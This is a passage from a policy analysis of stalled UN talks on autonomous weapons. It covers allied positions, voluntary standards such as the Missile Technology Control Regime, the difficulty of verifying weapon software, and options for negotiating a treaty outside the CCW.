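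Interoperability may still affect which treaty details an ally will accept. During the cluster munition talks, the United States warned its allies that a ban on assistance would damage combined planning and training. Similar warnings about autonomous weapons could influence allies more than their votes indicate, because governments deliver such warnings in private and the CCW talks have not yet reached a clause on joint operations. For now, interoperability appears to influence Britain's position but appears too weak a concern to determine the position of most allies.

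### Do voluntary standards lead to law or replace it?

Some voluntary agreements have helped the treaty talks. The 2019 guiding principles were not binding, but they recognized that the control a weapon needs depends on its context, and the rolling text built on this idea. Treaty drafters can save years if governments have already agreed on the main terms.

A government can also offer voluntary standards instead of a treaty, as the United States did in November. The UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI recorded a concern that initiatives outside the UN could fragment discussion of the subject and undermine talks that include everyone. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes a "patchwork of voluntary pledges" as one possible outcome if the CCW fails.

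NATO members that endorsed voluntary standards for military AI were more likely to have supported negotiations, which suggests that such standards don't usually replace law. Of the 24 that endorsed the recommendations of the 2026 REAIM summit on military AI, 15 had signed the 2025 statement on negotiations. Of the eight that didn't endorse them, only Montenegro and North Macedonia had signed it. The REAIM endorsements came after the statement, so they can't have caused any country to sign it. Governments that favor rules are probably more inclined to support both voluntary standards and law.

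Britain fits the replacement theory better, because it endorses voluntary principles and resists binding ones. The United States doesn't fit either theory neatly. It promoted its own political declaration and voted for the General Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024, then stopped supporting both.

### What seven allies did about missiles

The Missile Technology Control Regime shows how far governments can go with a voluntary agreement rather than a treaty. The United States, Britain, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced it in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Members apply a common list of controlled items through their own export licences. Under the strictest rules, they are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

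The seven didn't wait for the Soviet Union, since they made much of the equipment that other countries wanted and could restrict the supply themselves. Membership later grew to 35, including Russia from 1995. China never joined but adopted similar export controls. The regime made missile programmes slower and more expensive but didn't stop determined governments such as North Korea's.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary standard for missile exports set in 1987, never led to binding international law. The code of conduct on ballistic missiles that governments added in 2002 was voluntary too. The regime did not clearly prevent a treaty, though, because there is no sign that governments were close to one in 1987.

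Allies could copy parts of this arrangement, for example by agreeing not to export any loitering munition that lacks a working stop control and a record of its targets. A small group could start, and each government would enforce the rule through the export licences it already issues. Turkey and Israel would need to take part, because both make such weapons and a buyer refused by one supplier could turn to another.

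The comparison is weaker in two respects. The missile rules mostly limit what other countries can buy, while a standard for human control would limit the members' own forces, which is a much larger concession. Customs officers can also look for the specialized engines and guidance equipment that a long-range missile needs, whereas target-recognition software can run on commercial chips and be sent abroad in seconds.

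The United States wanted the regime to loosen its rules for exporting large drones, but the other members did not agree. In 2020 the United States announced that it would nonetheless treat drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour as less sensitive. An ally could also reinterpret its promise about autonomous weapons without changing the wording.

### Russia, China and software nobody can inspect

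An agreement among allies would not bind Russia or China. Russia reportedly comes closest to fielding a drone that can run a whole attack by itself, and its conduct in Geneva gives little reason to expect restraint in return. China's position is less clear. It abstained on the 2025 resolution, but according to Bot Mutiny's summary it expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. A protocol could constrain China little if its definition of autonomous weapons were narrow, and China has insisted on limiting the talks to "lethal" weapons.

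The United States told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had that same week discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. An understanding between the two presidents could matter more than many other countries' signatures, but neither government had turned the conversation into a commitment that an ally could rely on.

Reciprocity matters more for some rules than for others. A working stop control, a tested recognition model and a log of targets help an army avoid shooting its own side, whether or not the enemy has them. The RAF, which lost a Tornado to a US Patriot battery in 2003, would have benefited from a better-designed Patriot regardless of what Iraq did. But requiring a person to approve every shot can slow a defence against a mass attack while the attacker follows no such rule. Allies can adopt the first three measures even if their adversaries don't, but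 governments near Russia will hesitate to require human approval for every shot.

Verification is difficult even with a willing partner. An inspector can count landmines in a warehouse but can't tell from the outside whether a munition needs human approval to attack, and a software update can change that overnight.

Engineers can partly solve this problem by computing a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector can compute the fingerprint again a year later to confirm that the file is the same. But the owner must allow access to the weapon, and the inspector can't rule out a second version stored elsewhere. Allies might accept such checks on equipment that joins a shared network, but Russia almost certainly would not accept them.

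Investigators could also examine wreckage. If a munition had no radio receiver, it could not have waited for an operator's approval after launch, and no one could have stopped it remotely. Violating a ban on searching for targets without a radio link would therefore leave some physical evidence. Finding a receiver, however, wouldn't show that anyone had used it. The dispute over whether the Turkish-made Kargu-2 acted autonomously in Libya shows how little outsiders can learn after a strike.

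The Ottawa Convention on landmines also lacks routine inspections, but researchers can often detect violations from the mines and the people they injure. Violations of a treaty on autonomy would leave less evidence of this kind. The treaty could still change what its members buy and train for, since most governments that join a treaty intend to follow it, but it would give an anxious ally little proof that an adversary was complying.

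### Taking the talks elsewhere

Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. They could negotiate on their own, as governments did over landmines and cluster munitions, or ask the General Assembly to start a process that no single country could veto. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition treaty, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

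A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could be finished faster, but its main drawback is that important states might not join. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reported, but many of them may want it only inside the CCW. The 2025 statement called specifically for negotiations "within the CCW", and France has opposed comprehensive new rules negotiated outside it. An independent treaty might begin without France, Britain, Turkey or the United States. It would then cover few of the companies that build these weapons, and its members would face the questions that arose over cluster munitions about helping allies outside the treaty.

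Threats to leave the Geneva talks have also become somewhat less credible. In 2021 a campaigner predicted that countries such as New Zealand and Austria would soon begin negotiations elsewhere. Five years later both were still negotiating in Geneva and sponsoring a proposal that Russia could block.

Supporters could instead use the next two years to finish a text in the CCW and take it to the General Assembly if Russia blocks it again. This approach worked for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales. Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the treaty in March 2013, and within a week the General Assembly adopted the same text by a large majority, with the United States voting in favour. That text was ready for signature when the talks failed, so supporters would need an equally complete draft to do the same in 2028. They would also have to keep Russia and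 the United States from weakening it during the negotiations.
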